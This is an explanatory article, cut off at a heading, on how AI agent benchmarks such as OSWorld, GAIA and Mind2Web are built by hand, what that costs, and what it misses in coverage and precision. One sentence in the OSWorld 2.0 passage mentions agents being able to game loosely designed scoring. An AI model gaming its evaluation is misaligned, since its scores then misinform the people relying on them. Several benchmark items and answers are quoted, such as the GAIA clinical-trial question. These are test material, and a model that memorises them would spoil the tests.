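# Why hand-written tasks limit the size and variety of AI agent benchmarks

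## What is a task specification, and who writes it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until it stops or reaches a step limit. A web agent does this in a browser. A computer-use agent operates a whole computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and often also uses code and other tools. People already use agents to search, fill in forms, manage files and do tasks that involve several applications.

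A benchmark is a set of tasks and a method for scoring them, which researchers use to compare agents and track progress over time. The main result is usually a success rate, so an agent that completes 40 tasks out of 100 scores 40%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this number comes at the end of a pipeline in which somebody builds the tasks, software records what the agent does, a scoring method turns the record into a verdict, and somebody reports the average. A mistake in building the tasks therefore affects the final score. For example, an agent gets a zero for failing an impossible task, just as it would for failing a possible one.

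People wrote most of the tasks in these benchmarks, one at a time. Some researchers now think this is why the benchmarks stay small and cover so little. Whether they are right depends partly on what a person has to write for each task.

### The three parts of a task

To test an agent on a computer task, someone has to supply a task specification, which consists of an instruction, an initial state and a checker. The instruction is the request, in ordinary language. The initial state is what the agent finds when it starts, such as files, open programs, accounts and web pages. The checker determines whether the agent did the task, and it can be a program, a reference answer or a judge. The environment is the website, application or machine where the agent acts, and one environment can host hundreds of tasks.

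*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, formally defines a task as a partially observable Markov decision process $(S, O, A, T, R)$, a standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. $S$ is the set of states the computer can be in, $O$ is what the agent can observe, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. The transition function $T: S \times A \to S$ gives the state that follows each action, and the reward function $R: S \times A \to [0,1]$ gives the score. Ubuntu and its applications already supply $S$ and $T$, since they respond to clicks whether or not anyone is running a test. But they have no built-in way to check whether a user's request was fulfilled, so someone has to write $R$ for each task, along with the instruction and the machine's starting state.

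### One task from OSWorld

OSWorld's documentation shows a simple task in full. The user asks the computer, "can you turn the webpage I'm looking at into a PDF file", and wants the file saved to the desktop with its default name and no margins. The task's author got the idea from a tutorial website.

The agent works in a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software, which the benchmark's code can return to a saved snapshot before each attempt. A configuration file then lists what to do before the agent starts. For the PDF task it has three steps:

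1. Launch Google Chrome with a debugging port open.
2. Start a small relay program that forwards traffic to that port, so that software outside the virtual machine can reach the browser.
3. Open a blog post by Lilian Weng about agents built on language models.

The instruction would make no sense without the blog post, because the user would have no page to look at. Xie and colleagues want many of their tasks to begin in the middle of somebody's work like this. They use setup steps instead of saving a separate snapshot for every task because each snapshot would take gigabytes.

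Once the agent declares that it has finished, the evaluation code fetches the file on the desktop with the exact name Chrome would give the page by default. It also makes a reference PDF from the same web address, and a function called `compare_pdfs` compares the two. The agent can use the print menu or a keyboard shortcut, as long as the right file is there at the end. A correct PDF under a different name would fail, which is fair only because the instruction mentions the default name.

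So the three parts depend on one another. The same blog post appears in the setup, in the reference file and, through its title, in the filename that the checker expects. Anyone who wanted to use another page would have to change all of these and then check that the comparison still worked. The task also depends on a live website. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark, notes that the machines are connected to the internet. The configuration file therefore records that the website may block the machine's address, and that the chance of the page changing is "medium", since Weng could edit the post.

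Other OSWorld checkers follow the same pattern. A "getter" retrieves something from the machine, such as a spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or the text of a window, and a "metric" checks it. The task's author picks both from a shared library and writes new ones when nothing fits, so the benchmark has 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks. If a task has several acceptable outcomes, the author has to think of each one and join them with an "or". Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, for example because a forum user asked for a feature that does not exist, and the agent earns the point on these by declaring failure.

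### How four benchmarks fill the three parts

Tasks in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) are much simpler to specify than those in OSWorld, because each of the 466 questions has a single short answer. One question asks for the enrolment in a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website, and the answer is 90. Another comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. The initial state is the open web as it is that day, plus the attached file if there is one. The scoring code standardizes the format of the agent's answer and checks for a near-exact match, so nobody has to program a checker for each question. This limits the benchmark to tasks that end in a short fact. Mialon and colleagues left out uploading files, posting comments and booking meetings, because an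 agent that practised these on real websites would be spamming them.

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) use a recorded demonstration as the checker. They picked 137 popular websites. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, proposed tasks for those sites and carried them out in a browser that logged every step as a page element plus an operation (click, type or select). The agent sees saved copies of the pages instead of the live site. At each step it receives the task description, the current page and the steps so far, and must predict the next one. Xie and colleagues object that this kind of scoring assumes one correct route and penalises an agent that finds another.

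A language model had a small part in writing Mind2Web's tasks. ChatGPT produced 50 seed tasks for each website, and the annotation tool showed the worker ten of them at random. Workers had instructions not to use the seeds directly, and Deng and colleagues rejected proposals that were too similar to them.

MiniWoB, which is several years older than Mind2Web, comes from *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a platform where agents learn to do web tasks with keyboard and mouse. Some of the platform's tasks resemble Mind2Web's. Crowd workers wrote questions and showed how to answer them on real websites, and the researchers cached the traffic so that the sites would behave the same way later. The MiniWoB tasks instead use tiny pages that a programmer made for the purpose, each containing its own reward function. Tasks in the extended version, MiniWoB++, include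 clicking a named button, picking a date, dragging numbers into order and dealing with a toy email inbox (Farama Foundation, *Environments List*). Counts of MiniWoB++ tasks vary with what one includes. Deng and colleagues give 100, and Xie and colleagues give 125.

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Instruction | Initial state | Checker | What a person wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB | August 2017 | 100 or more, with MiniWoB++ | A sentence, often with values that code fills in | A small page that code builds | A reward function in the page | The code behind all three parts |
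| Mind2Web | June 2023 | 2,350 | A goal on a named website | Saved copies of real pages | A recorded human demonstration | The goal and the demonstration |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 466 | A question | The open web, sometimes with an attached file | One short answer | The question and the answer |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369 | A user's request | A virtual machine with files and programs in place | A script that inspects the machine afterwards | All three parts |

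Xie and colleagues adapted 84 of OSWorld's 369 tasks from earlier datasets, including Mind2Web and GAIA. Eight other tasks need Google Drive and often fail to start, so XLANG Lab states on its *OSWorld* project page that researchers may leave them out and report results on the remaining 361.

### The complaint about human authorship

*Graph2Eval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) argues against relying on hand-written tasks. It lists GAIA, MiniWoB and Mind2Web among the datasets that people built mostly by hand. It acknowledges that OSWorld and similar benchmarks have more interactive environments, but says their task specifications are "still predominantly defined through human annotation, which limits scalability and diversity". It argues that adding tasks takes substantial human effort, both to construct a controlled environment and to work out tasks from a website's content. It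 also raises a concern about memorisation, comparing a fixed benchmark to a set of exercises that a student repeats until he or she remembers the answers.

The complaint combines a factual claim, that people write the tasks, with a causal claim, that this is what limits the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues support the causal claim by pointing to the benchmarks themselves, but cite no measurement of what hand-writing costs or leaves out. They also propose a remedy, a program that generates tasks from a map of documents and web pages. Having a remedy to offer doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to test the causal claim separately.

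Newer work also supports the factual half. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) released 108 much longer tasks in June 2026, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, designing each task, making its input files, setting up the environment and programming the evaluation. The team also tried having a language model propose tasks. It produced proposals quickly, but the input files were unrealistic, the workflows strung unrelated operations together, and the designs overlooked alternative solutions in ways that left room for agents to game the scoring. The team used the proposals only as a source of ideas. It had already built one such benchmark by hand and knew how much work that took, so its decision to do so again is some evidence that human authorship improves quality, though it is little evidence about whether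 the same quality will always require human authorship.

The complaint about hand-written tasks applies only partly to MiniWoB. In a sample task from Farama Foundation's *Creating a Custom Environment*, a tutorial for MiniWoB++, one function picks a whole number from 2 to 5, writes an instruction to click a button that many times and then submit, builds the page, and gives a positive reward only if the number of clicks is correct. A person wrote the function, which then generates the individual instances, and the instruction and the checker always match because they use the same variable. But the function can produce only four different instructions, all of which require the same skill. Some MiniWoB++ tasks also vary the wording, with 30 or 100 sentence templates for a request about an email inbox. Someone still has to write a new page and a new reward function for each new kind of task.

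### What is supposed to be limited

"Scalability and diversity" plus the worry about memorisation make three separate claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

A program can help increase the number of tasks in a benchmark. Xie and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists about 23,000 task instances for WorkArena, which tests agents on business software. A program can produce all of them by filling in the blanks in 29 task templates.

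A benchmark's variety is how much its tasks differ in what the agent has to do, where it starts and what counts as success. WorkArena has about 60 times as many task instances as OSWorld. But OSWorld's 369 tasks have 302 different initial states, and Xie and colleagues count 134 evaluation functions in it against 7 in WorkArena. These counts are rough proxies for variety, since two functions may test nearly the same thing, but they are enough to show that a large benchmark can have little variety.

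A benchmark's useful life is how long it can distinguish between agents, before the answers leak or the best agents get nearly everything right. This has less to do with who wrote the tasks. OSWorld's best agent completed 12.24% of its tasks in April 2024, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. Most of that rise presumably came from better agents, which would also have outgrown machine-written tasks of the same difficulty. Authorship mainly affects how fast people can replace tasks that are no longer useful, and the sources disagree about this. Mialon and colleagues called their questions "easy to create" and expected that if memorisation became a serious problem, people could write new ones from the published guidelines. Chen and colleagues think the effort of writing tasks is the bottleneck.

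## What does it cost to write a task by hand?

Several benchmark teams counted the hours they spent writing tasks. A GAIA question took about two hours and an OSWorld task about five. Both teams spent much of that time making sure the task was possible and the scoring would be fair.

### Writing a question with one right answer

GAIA has no checkers to program, so nearly all the work of building it is writing and answering questions. Mialon and colleagues wrote the first questions themselves, then gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a company that supplies people for such work, and asked for more. A new question had to draw on a source that was unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia. Its answer had to be short, stay the same over time and appear nowhere on the internet in plain text. Partway through, the team also began checking that the website's owner allowed automated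 visitors. The writer of each question also answered it and recorded the steps, tools and time this took. The clinical-trial question took eight steps and eight minutes to answer.

Two other annotators then answered each question independently. If both reached the writer's answer, the question passed. If not, someone had to find out why. For example, a web page may have changed since the question was written, and the writer can easily miss that the question doesn't say which version it means.

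The annotators wrote 623 questions, and 68% of them were valid as written. Harder questions failed more often:

| Level | Steps needed | Valid as written | Average time for a person to answer | Questions released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to about 5 | 75% | 6.8 minutes | 146 |
| 2 | About 5 to 10 | 68% | 10.5 minutes | 245 |
| 3 | Any number | 47% | 17.7 minutes | 75 |

The released set has 466 questions, 75% of the 623 drafted. If the team kept every valid draft, about 40 of the released questions failed at first and were repaired.

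The validators' own mistakes added work. Mialon and colleagues counted a question as valid if both validators gave the writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. On valid questions, 92% of the validators' answers were right, so one of the two validators was wrong on about 16% of these questions, and on about 25% of those at Level 3. Each time, someone had to work out that the fault was in the validator's answer and not in the question.

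Mialon and colleagues estimate that "the creation of a question" takes two hours of annotator time, including both validations and any repairs. They do not say whether this means a drafted question or a released one. GAIA took about 930 hours if they mean released questions, or about 1,250 hours (2.7 per released question) if they mean drafted ones. Drafted questions seem the more natural reading, since every draft went through validation. Neither total includes the researchers' own time.

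Answering the questions took a small part of the 120 minutes. A person needs about 10 minutes per question on average across the released set, so two validators need about 21 minutes. The rest went to writing the questions, recording the steps and resolving disagreements. Mialon and colleagues say that most of the work is removing ambiguity. They argue that the expense is worthwhile because a team pays for annotation once, whereas an ambiguous benchmark gives untrustworthy results every time someone uses it.

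### Recording a demonstration

Deng and colleagues divided the work on Mind2Web into four stages and did the first and last themselves. They first chose three to five popular websites in each of 31 subject areas, using US traffic rankings. Crowd workers then proposed tasks, and the researchers screened every proposal for quality and variety before anyone recorded it.

During the demonstration, the worker had to confirm the chosen page element at every step. Tasks average 7.3 actions, so the released set contains about 17,000 actions. Finally, the researchers reviewed all 2,411 demonstrations. They discarded 61, reworded 390 task descriptions to match what the worker had actually done, and removed unnecessary steps from 187.

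This stage's 97% yield is not comparable to GAIA's 75%, because the 97% leaves out proposals that the researchers had already rejected.

Mind2Web's method saves labour because the same recording serves as the checker and shows that the task was possible on the day it was recorded. Nobody has to program a test of the result or think through the other ways of reaching it. However, the method requires scoring agents against a single route, which OSWorld criticises.

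### Writing setup files and checkers

OSWorld's tasks took nine computer science students, all of them authors of the paper, more than three months and about 1,800 hours. That is 4.9 hours for each of the 369 tasks. Xie and colleagues also say how long the separate stages took:

| Stage | Reported time | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting examples and writing instructions | About 400 hours in all | 400 hours |
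| Building the initial state | About 1 hour per task | 370 hours |
| Writing and testing the checker | About 2 hours per task | 740 hours |
| Four rounds of checks | Over 400 hours in all | 400 hours |

The stages add up to about 1,900 hours, which is close to the reported total given how rough the averages are. Checkers account for nearly 40% of those hours, while collecting examples and writing instructions together take up only about a fifth.

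Checkers take so long to write partly because the author has to get information out of software that was not built to reveal it. To check an account in the email program Thunderbird, the team had to work out how to decrypt its stored account data. For the code editor VS Code, they wrote extensions. Some correct answers, such as a paper's citation count, change over time, so the checker has to look up the current value when the agent finishes. The shared library of functions helps, but the team still wrote about one function for every three tasks.

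Other people then checked the work. Two authors reviewed each proposed instruction for feasibility and ambiguity. Once the setup and checker were ready, two authors who had not worked on the task tried to complete it and reported unclear wording, crashes, and checkers that accepted wrong results or rejected correct ones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that more time would have removed more errors. The 1,800 hours do not include the later repairs that produced OSWorld-Verified.

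Complicated tasks took longer to write. The team spent 650 hours on 268 tasks that use a single application, or 2.4 hours each, and 750 hours on 101 tasks that combine several applications, or 7.4 hours each. Both figures leave out the final checks. One reason for the difference is that the internet has plenty of tutorials for single programs but few examples of work that combines them, so the team had to invent many of the multi-application tasks.

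### What one more task costs

A simple model makes these cases easier to compare. Suppose a team wants $N$ tasks in its finished benchmark. Let $F$ be the fixed cost of the environment, $d$ the cost of drafting one task with its initial state, $k$ the cost of its checker, and $v$ the cost of validating it. Let $y$ be the yield, the share of drafts that survive. The total cost is then

$$C = F + N \cdot \frac{d + k + v}{y}$$

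In GAIA, $F$ is close to zero because the environment is the open web. If the two hours apply to each draft, then $d + k + v = 2$ and $y = 0.75$, which gives the 2.7 hours per released question above. If nobody had repaired any questions, the yield would have been 75% at Level 1 and 47% at Level 3. A released Level 3 question would then have taken 1.6 times as many hours as a Level 1 question, even if both took equally long to draft and validate, which they presumably don't.

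The formula applies when every bad draft goes through all the stages before it is rejected. Teams can reduce the time per kept task by screening drafts early. Suppose drafting takes one hour, writing the checker two and validation one, and half of all drafts are bad. If the team rejects the bad drafts only at the end, each kept task takes eight hours. If it rejects them right after drafting, each kept task takes five hours, because the bad drafts skip the other two stages. Deng and colleagues likewise screened proposals before recording demonstrations.

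Fixed costs should matter less as a benchmark grows, because more tasks share them, but only if the new tasks use the same environment. *OSWorld 2.0* describes 31 websites built on a common framework, including copies of an email service and a team chat. The email site is used in 14 tasks and the chat site in 11, but 30 of the benchmark's applications and websites appear in only one task each. The cost of building a website for a single task is part of the cost of that task, and belongs in $d$. A team can therefore save money by reusing environments, but it gives up some variety.

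### Why longer tasks cost more

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, fewer than a third as many as the original OSWorld, and lists 36 contributors, ten of them advisers. Twelve "core contributors" each annotated at least five tasks, and some of them also built websites or helped write the paper. The number of contributors is a poor measure of hours worked, but it suggests much more effort per task than the nine students put into the original.

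Ideas for long tasks are hard to find. Companies rarely publish their complete workflows, which often involve sensitive data or private software, and public tutorials tend to cover introductory material. The team tried four sources of ideas:

- **Its own annotators**, the main source, first had to learn the relevant software from videos, documentation and practice. A second annotator reviewed each draft before anyone built it.
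- **Interviews with practitioners** gave good ideas but were expensive to scale.
- **Questionnaires** were quick to send out and produced few usable tasks. Respondents had trouble judging how complex a task should be, and rarely answered follow-up questions.
- **A language model** produced many proposals quickly, with the faults described earlier.

The questionnaires and the language model both had a low $d$ and a low $y$, so their cheap drafts did not lead to cheap finished tasks.

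Validation also takes longer for longer tasks, because the only sure way to check that a person can complete a task is to have someone do it. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes about 1.6 hours, or 48 times as long. Two people had to complete every task in each benchmark. At the median time per task, this would take about 25 hours for OSWorld and about 350 hours for OSWorld 2.0. The second figure is probably too low, since it leaves out the time spent writing up problems and retrying tasks after revisions.

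Still, validation as a whole need not take 48 times as long. Doing the tasks can account for only a small part of the 400 hours that Xie and colleagues spent on checks. Most of that time must have gone to diagnosing and fixing problems, and the time needed for that may grow more slowly than the length of the task.

The checker grows too, with an average of 27 checkpoints per OSWorld 2.0 task and nearly 3,000 in all, and each can be wrong. The team used AI for some of this work. A coding agent wrote the first set of tests for each task's scoring. After the human attempts, several leading agents tried the task and exposed solutions that its author had not thought of, and people then had to decide what to change.

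Length probably lowers the yield as well. Suppose each step has an independent 4% chance of containing an ambiguity. Then 75% of 7-step tasks and 48% of 18-step tasks would be sound, close to GAIA's figures for Level 1 and Level 3. Real errors are surely less regular, but if anything like this holds, almost no draft with hundreds of steps would be sound at first, and a team would have to repair its drafts instead of discarding them. The OSWorld 2.0 team did this, revising a task after any disagreement and removing it only if it stayed infeasible or ambiguous. The paper lists cost among the benchmark's limitations: "Scaling the benchmark remains costly."

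On the other hand, a long task tests more work. An OSWorld task took about 150 times as long to make as it takes to do. At that ratio, an OSWorld 2.0 task would take 240 hours to make, and the real figure may well be lower. Long tasks could therefore take less time to make per hour of work tested. But each one still takes longer to make, so a team with a fixed budget will make fewer of them.

More detailed scoring can require a lot of labour even when the number of tasks stays about the same. OSWorld-Pro, from September 2026, scores agents on more than 2,800 subgoals in a little over 300 tasks. It draws on more than 67,000 human annotations, roughly 200 per task and 24 per subgoal. It uses model judges to decide whether an agent has met each subgoal, and much of the human effort presumably went into making sure their decisions match people's.

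### Comparing people with a language model

*AgentSynth* (Jingxu Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the price of hand-written tasks with that of tasks from its own program, in which language models propose small subtasks, carry them out and combine them into longer tasks. The comparison includes the benchmarks τ-bench, which covers retail and airline customer service, and TheAgentCompany, which covers office work such as programming and administration.

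| Benchmark | Typical steps | Human hours per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 20–30 | 2 | $4–$50 |
| OSWorld | 10–15 | 4.4 | $8.80–$110 |
| TheAgentCompany | 30–40 | 17 | $34–$425 |
| AgentSynth | 40–60 | None counted | $0.60 |

The ranges are wide because the assumed wages range from $2 to $25 an hour. The paper treats $25 as a reasonable baseline because graduate students built many of these datasets. Probably few people with the skills to write OSWorld's checkers would work for $2.

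Some of these hour estimates are more reliable than others. TheAgentCompany's figure comes from a reported 3,000 hours for 175 tasks. For τ-bench, *AgentSynth* takes a report that people inspected more than 40 trials per task and guesses three minutes per trial. The result is a lower bound because it leaves out the time spent designing the database and software interfaces. For OSWorld, *AgentSynth* divides 1,800 hours by 412 tasks, which include 43 Windows tasks adapted from the Ubuntu set. Dividing by the 369 original tasks gives 4.9 hours per task. If anything, all three choices make human labour look cheaper than it is.

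The $0.60 figure has larger problems. It is the price of the model's input and output for one trajectory, a record of an agent carrying out a chain of about six subtasks in 50 steps. By the paper's own calculation, a single task costs only $0.10, because each trajectory yields six tasks. These tasks overlap heavily, since each one extends the one before. The price also leaves out the work of designing the program, running the virtual machines and building OSWorld's environment, which AgentSynth uses but other people made.

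It also doesn't clearly include failed attempts. In a separate experiment, the program produced a complete trajectory for 52% of the longest tasks. At that rate, if failures cost as much as successes, the price would rise to about $1.15, which is still very low.

The most important difference is that AgentSynth uses a model judge instead of a checker written for each task. The judge looks at screenshots to decide whether the agent succeeded, and it agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time. In a stress test, it also accepted 12% of slightly wrong results, such as a file saved under almost the right name. Some such errors are acceptable in a training set, but they are more serious in a benchmark, especially when scores are low. The first agents that Xie, Xu and colleagues tested completed at most 4% of the hardest tasks, and a judge that wrongly passed one failed attempt in 25 could produce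 a score like that even if the agents completed none.

So the table compares two useful but different products, a benchmark task that several people have checked and a trajectory that a model has checked. Mialon and colleagues make a similar distinction when they suggest that a program could generate training questions like GAIA's if it did not have to guarantee that each had a single correct answer.

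A fairer comparison would give the generated task the same checks as an OSWorld task, which costs about $120 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour. If two people each spend ten minutes trying the generated task, its cost rises from $1.15 to about $9.50. Nearly 90% of that is human labour, but the task is still about 13 times cheaper than OSWorld's. Adding a hand-written checker, at OSWorld's rate of two hours, raises the cost to about $60, or half the cost of an OSWorld task. A checker for a task with 50 steps would probably take more than two hours to write, so the true saving might be smaller.

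AgentSynth produced more than 6,000 tasks. Writing 6,000 by hand at OSWorld's rate would take about 29,000 hours, or around 15 people working full-time for a year, and cost about $735,000. A large company could afford that, but it is too much work for nine students in their spare time. If a program drafted the tasks while people still tried each one and wrote its checker, the work would fall to about 14,000 hours. If a model judge also did the scoring, so that people only tried the tasks, it would fall to about 2,000 hours.

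## What do small hand-written task sets fail to cover or measure?

People use benchmarks to estimate how well an agent would handle all the work they might give it, but a benchmark tests the agent on only a few hundred examples. If some kinds of work had no chance of entering the set, the estimate can be wrong however many tasks there are. A small set also makes the estimate imprecise for the kinds of work it does include.

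### Which tasks had a chance of getting in?

Benchmark teams write tasks that they think of or find online, and keep the ones they can set up and check. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) calls the result a convenience sample. A random sample would have to be drawn from a list of everything people do with computers, and nobody has one.

| Benchmark | Where the tasks came from | What had little or no chance of entering |
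|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Annotators writing questions in English with short, stable answers | Requests in other languages, and anything that ends in posting, uploading or booking |
| Mind2Web | Crowd workers' ideas for 137 websites popular in the US | Obscure websites, sites used mainly in other countries, and companies' internal systems |
| OSWorld | Tutorials, forums and students' own ideas, mostly for open-source programs | Microsoft Office, Photoshop and other programs that don't run on Ubuntu |
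| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly the ideas of trained annotators at a university lab | Most expert software in medicine, law and finance |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. GAIA, for example, leaves out tasks that involve posting or booking, so a high GAIA score is little evidence that an agent will book the right flight.

OSWorld concentrates on eight applications: the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, and LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs. Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu and its open-source applications partly because these make it easier to set up tasks and check results. This was a reasonable way to save labour, since the checkers took the most work. However, it means that the choice of software depended partly on ease of checking, and many office workers use Microsoft Office rather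 than LibreOffice.

The team also judged possible examples partly by how many views and votes tutorials and forum posts had received. This favours problems that many people look up. Routine work that nobody needs help with, such as updating the same spreadsheet every Friday, was probably less likely to be included.

Mengqi Yuan, who co-led *OSWorld 2.0*, said in a September 2026 talk that the benchmark does not cover the expert software used in medicine, law and finance. That claim is slightly too strong for medicine, because two tasks use 3D Slicer, a program for viewing and marking up medical scans. The benchmark also has copies of banking and brokerage websites, but only the pages customers see, and an analyst at the bank would use other tools.

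People tend to write tasks about what they know. *OSWorld 2.0* lists 23 websites that the team built for particular workflows, and nine of them concern university life, including a ranking of computer science departments, a course planner and a reimbursement portal. To compare its tasks with the wider economy, the team matched them to occupations and weighted the occupations by total wages. Document preparation was the largest category, at 23.8%, followed by software and databases at 17.8% and finance and operations analysis at 16.3%. This is some evidence of breadth, but a spreadsheet task can count as finance without involving any of the software that banks use.

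Yuan thinks it is an open question whether agents need different abilities for medicine, law and finance or just more of the same ones. If they need different abilities, adding more reimbursement forms to the benchmark would not reveal it. Some gaps would also remain even if authors had more time. Testing agents on a hospital's record system, for example, requires a licence, realistic patient data and a way to read the result out of the software, whether a person or a program writes the tasks.

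### How fast combinations outrun authors

Much real work consists of simple operations in combination, and the number of possible combinations grows far faster than a team can write tasks. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, joined MiniWoB's small tasks together, so that an agent might have to tick some boxes, then enter a password, then close a dialog window. MiniWoB has about 104 base tasks, which give this many pairs and triples:

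$$\binom{104}{2} + \binom{104}{3} = 5{,}356 + 182{,}104 = 187{,}460$$

The paper gives 185,460, which looks like a one-digit typo. The total is about 1.1 million if the order of the parts matters. The researchers curated 50 combinations, a few of which have four to eight parts.

A program could not easily produce the remaining combinations, because each MiniWoB task is a self-contained page whose code is hard to combine with that of other tasks. The researchers also rejected combinations that were impossible or unrealistic. They would presumably reject many of the 187,460 for the same reasons, so the number of useful combinations missing is smaller than that total.

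Testing agents only on the base tasks would have given a misleading picture of their ability. General-purpose language models that worked from prompts and examples averaged 94.0% on the base tasks but 24.9% on the combined tasks. If success on each part were independent, an agent with a 94.0% success rate would complete 88% of pairs and 61% of chains of eight.

The agents' ranking also changed. On the base tasks, a prompted agent called Synapse beat HTML-T5++, a smaller model trained on demonstrations, by 98.5% to 95.2%. On the combined tasks, HTML-T5++ scored 61.5%, while the best prompted agent scored 28.7%, or 56.0% when it ran on the stronger GPT-4. Current agents would probably do much better, but the reversal shows that testing skills separately can be a poor guide to how well agents combine them.

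Still, a random sample of a few hundred of the 187,460 tasks would give a good estimate of how well an agent handles combinations on average, and the size of the pool would hardly matter. The 50 tasks in the study were not a random sample, because the researchers drew mostly on easy base tasks and then filtered the results by judgement.

### Asking people what they need done

For *AssistantBench*, Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people for web searches that they had recently needed to do and that took at least a few minutes. They also asked 35 professionals in fields such as biology, law and medicine for tasks from their work. The resulting 214 tasks cover 258 websites. Mind2Web has eleven times as many tasks but covers slightly more than half as many websites.

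Earlier web benchmarks mostly kept the agent on a single website or in closed copies of a few sites. In AssistantBench, the agent often has to work out where to look. For example, to find an early-morning fitness class for someone on holiday in New York, it has to find nearby gyms on a map and then read each gym's timetable. SeeAct, a leading web agent in 2024, scored 4.1%, while a language model that answered from memory scored 22.2%. The professionals' tasks were the hardest.

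The sample still depends on whom the team asked, as the 18 people were the researchers and others they knew. The participants found it difficult to come up with varied tasks and gave only a handful each, so crowd workers wrote another 102 by changing details of existing tasks, such as the actor in a question about films. Ease of checking shaped this benchmark too, because Yoran and colleagues removed questions whose answers would soon change and filtered out professional websites that require a login.

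*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lets users write their own tasks. A user sets up a virtual computer, types a request and watches two anonymous agents attempt it on identical machines. The user then votes for the better agent and judges whether each one succeeded. The ranking of 12 agents is based on 2,201 votes.

The users' requests averaged about 17 words, shorter than those in the fixed benchmarks, and their wording was nearly twice as unpredictable by a standard measure. Many requests had no single correct result or left out details such as where a file was. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won most often. The original OSWorld could not have measured this, because its instructions were not to ask the user questions. Wang and colleagues also found that agents forgot information during long tasks and made small editing errors, such as adding text instead of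 replacing it.

Some agents ranked differently in the arena than on OSWorld. CoAct-1, which writes code and calls tools as well as clicking, had a leading reported score of 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified. In the arena it came fifth, with 41.8% of its attempts judged correct. It was competitive on technical tasks, but on other tasks it often used a tool where a click would have worked better.

Users also reward things that OSWorld's checkers ignore, such as a good recovery from an error, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. A better test keeps the scoring the same and varies only the tasks. The team sorted 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and the agents ranked differently in the two groups. UI-TARS-1.5, for instance, did relatively better on the tasks that resembled OSWorld's.

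These users are not a random sample of computer users either. Paid crowd workers who were told to submit a real task made up 821 of the 1,058. Few people would probably upload confidential work files to a research website.

Other evidence suggests that the source of the tasks has little effect on rankings. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests how agents cooperate, with about two in five tasks based on real-world records and the rest on existing benchmarks and datasets. The second group was about 10 points harder, but the 24 entries ranked in almost the same order on both, with roughly 96% of pairs ordered the same way. The paper did not test computer use, so it does not directly contradict the arena. The results may differ because the clearest reversals, CoAct-1's and the one in MiniWoB, involve agents built in different ways, and a narrow set of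 tasks can happen to suit one design.

### How precise is a score?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. If an agent completes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score contains the agent's true success rate in the pool about 95% of the time.

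| Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 20.4 points | 10–90% | A small category in OSWorld 2.0 |
| 108 | 20.6% | 3.9 points | 13–28% | Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 |
| 369 | 83.5% | 1.9 points | 80–87% | Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified |
| 5,000 | 20.6% | 0.6 points | 19–22% | A hypothetical large benchmark |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. To get OSWorld 2.0's error down to one point at the same score, the team would need about 1,600 tasks, or 15 times as many as it wrote.

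*OSWorld 2.0*'s 108 tasks are enough to detect large improvements. The best score was 20.6% when the benchmark came out in June 2026, and by early September Claude Fable 5.1 had passed 45%, according to a report on the benchmark's presentation. That gain is about four times the standard error of the difference.

The small categories are a bigger problem. *OSWorld 2.0* labels its tasks with ten kinds of difficulty, two of which have only six tasks each: screens that change while the agent is thinking, and situations where the agent should ask the user for help. The paper concludes that Claude Opus 4.7 has better interaction judgement than GPT-5.5. Its clearest evidence is their average partial scores on the six tasks about asking for help, which were 52.0 and 43.1. Partial scores usually vary less than passes and fails, so the standard error is probably below 20 points, but the 8.9-point gap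 is only about half the credit for one task. The paper does warn readers to treat results for these categories as diagnostic rather than comprehensive.

Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each task several times averages out this noise but doesn't show how the agent would perform on other tasks. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks and reported a score of 90.8% plus or minus 1.8. The formula above gives about 4 points for a single run on 50 tasks. The 1.8 is too small as an estimate of the uncertainty about OSWorld-like tasks in general.

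Even the larger figure assumes that tasks are drawn at random, and hand-written tasks are not. If the same people write more tasks about the same programs, the standard error shrinks but the gaps in coverage remain. For example, 5,000 LibreOffice tasks would measure an agent's skill with LibreOffice very precisely, but not its skill with other programs.

### Why similar tasks count for less

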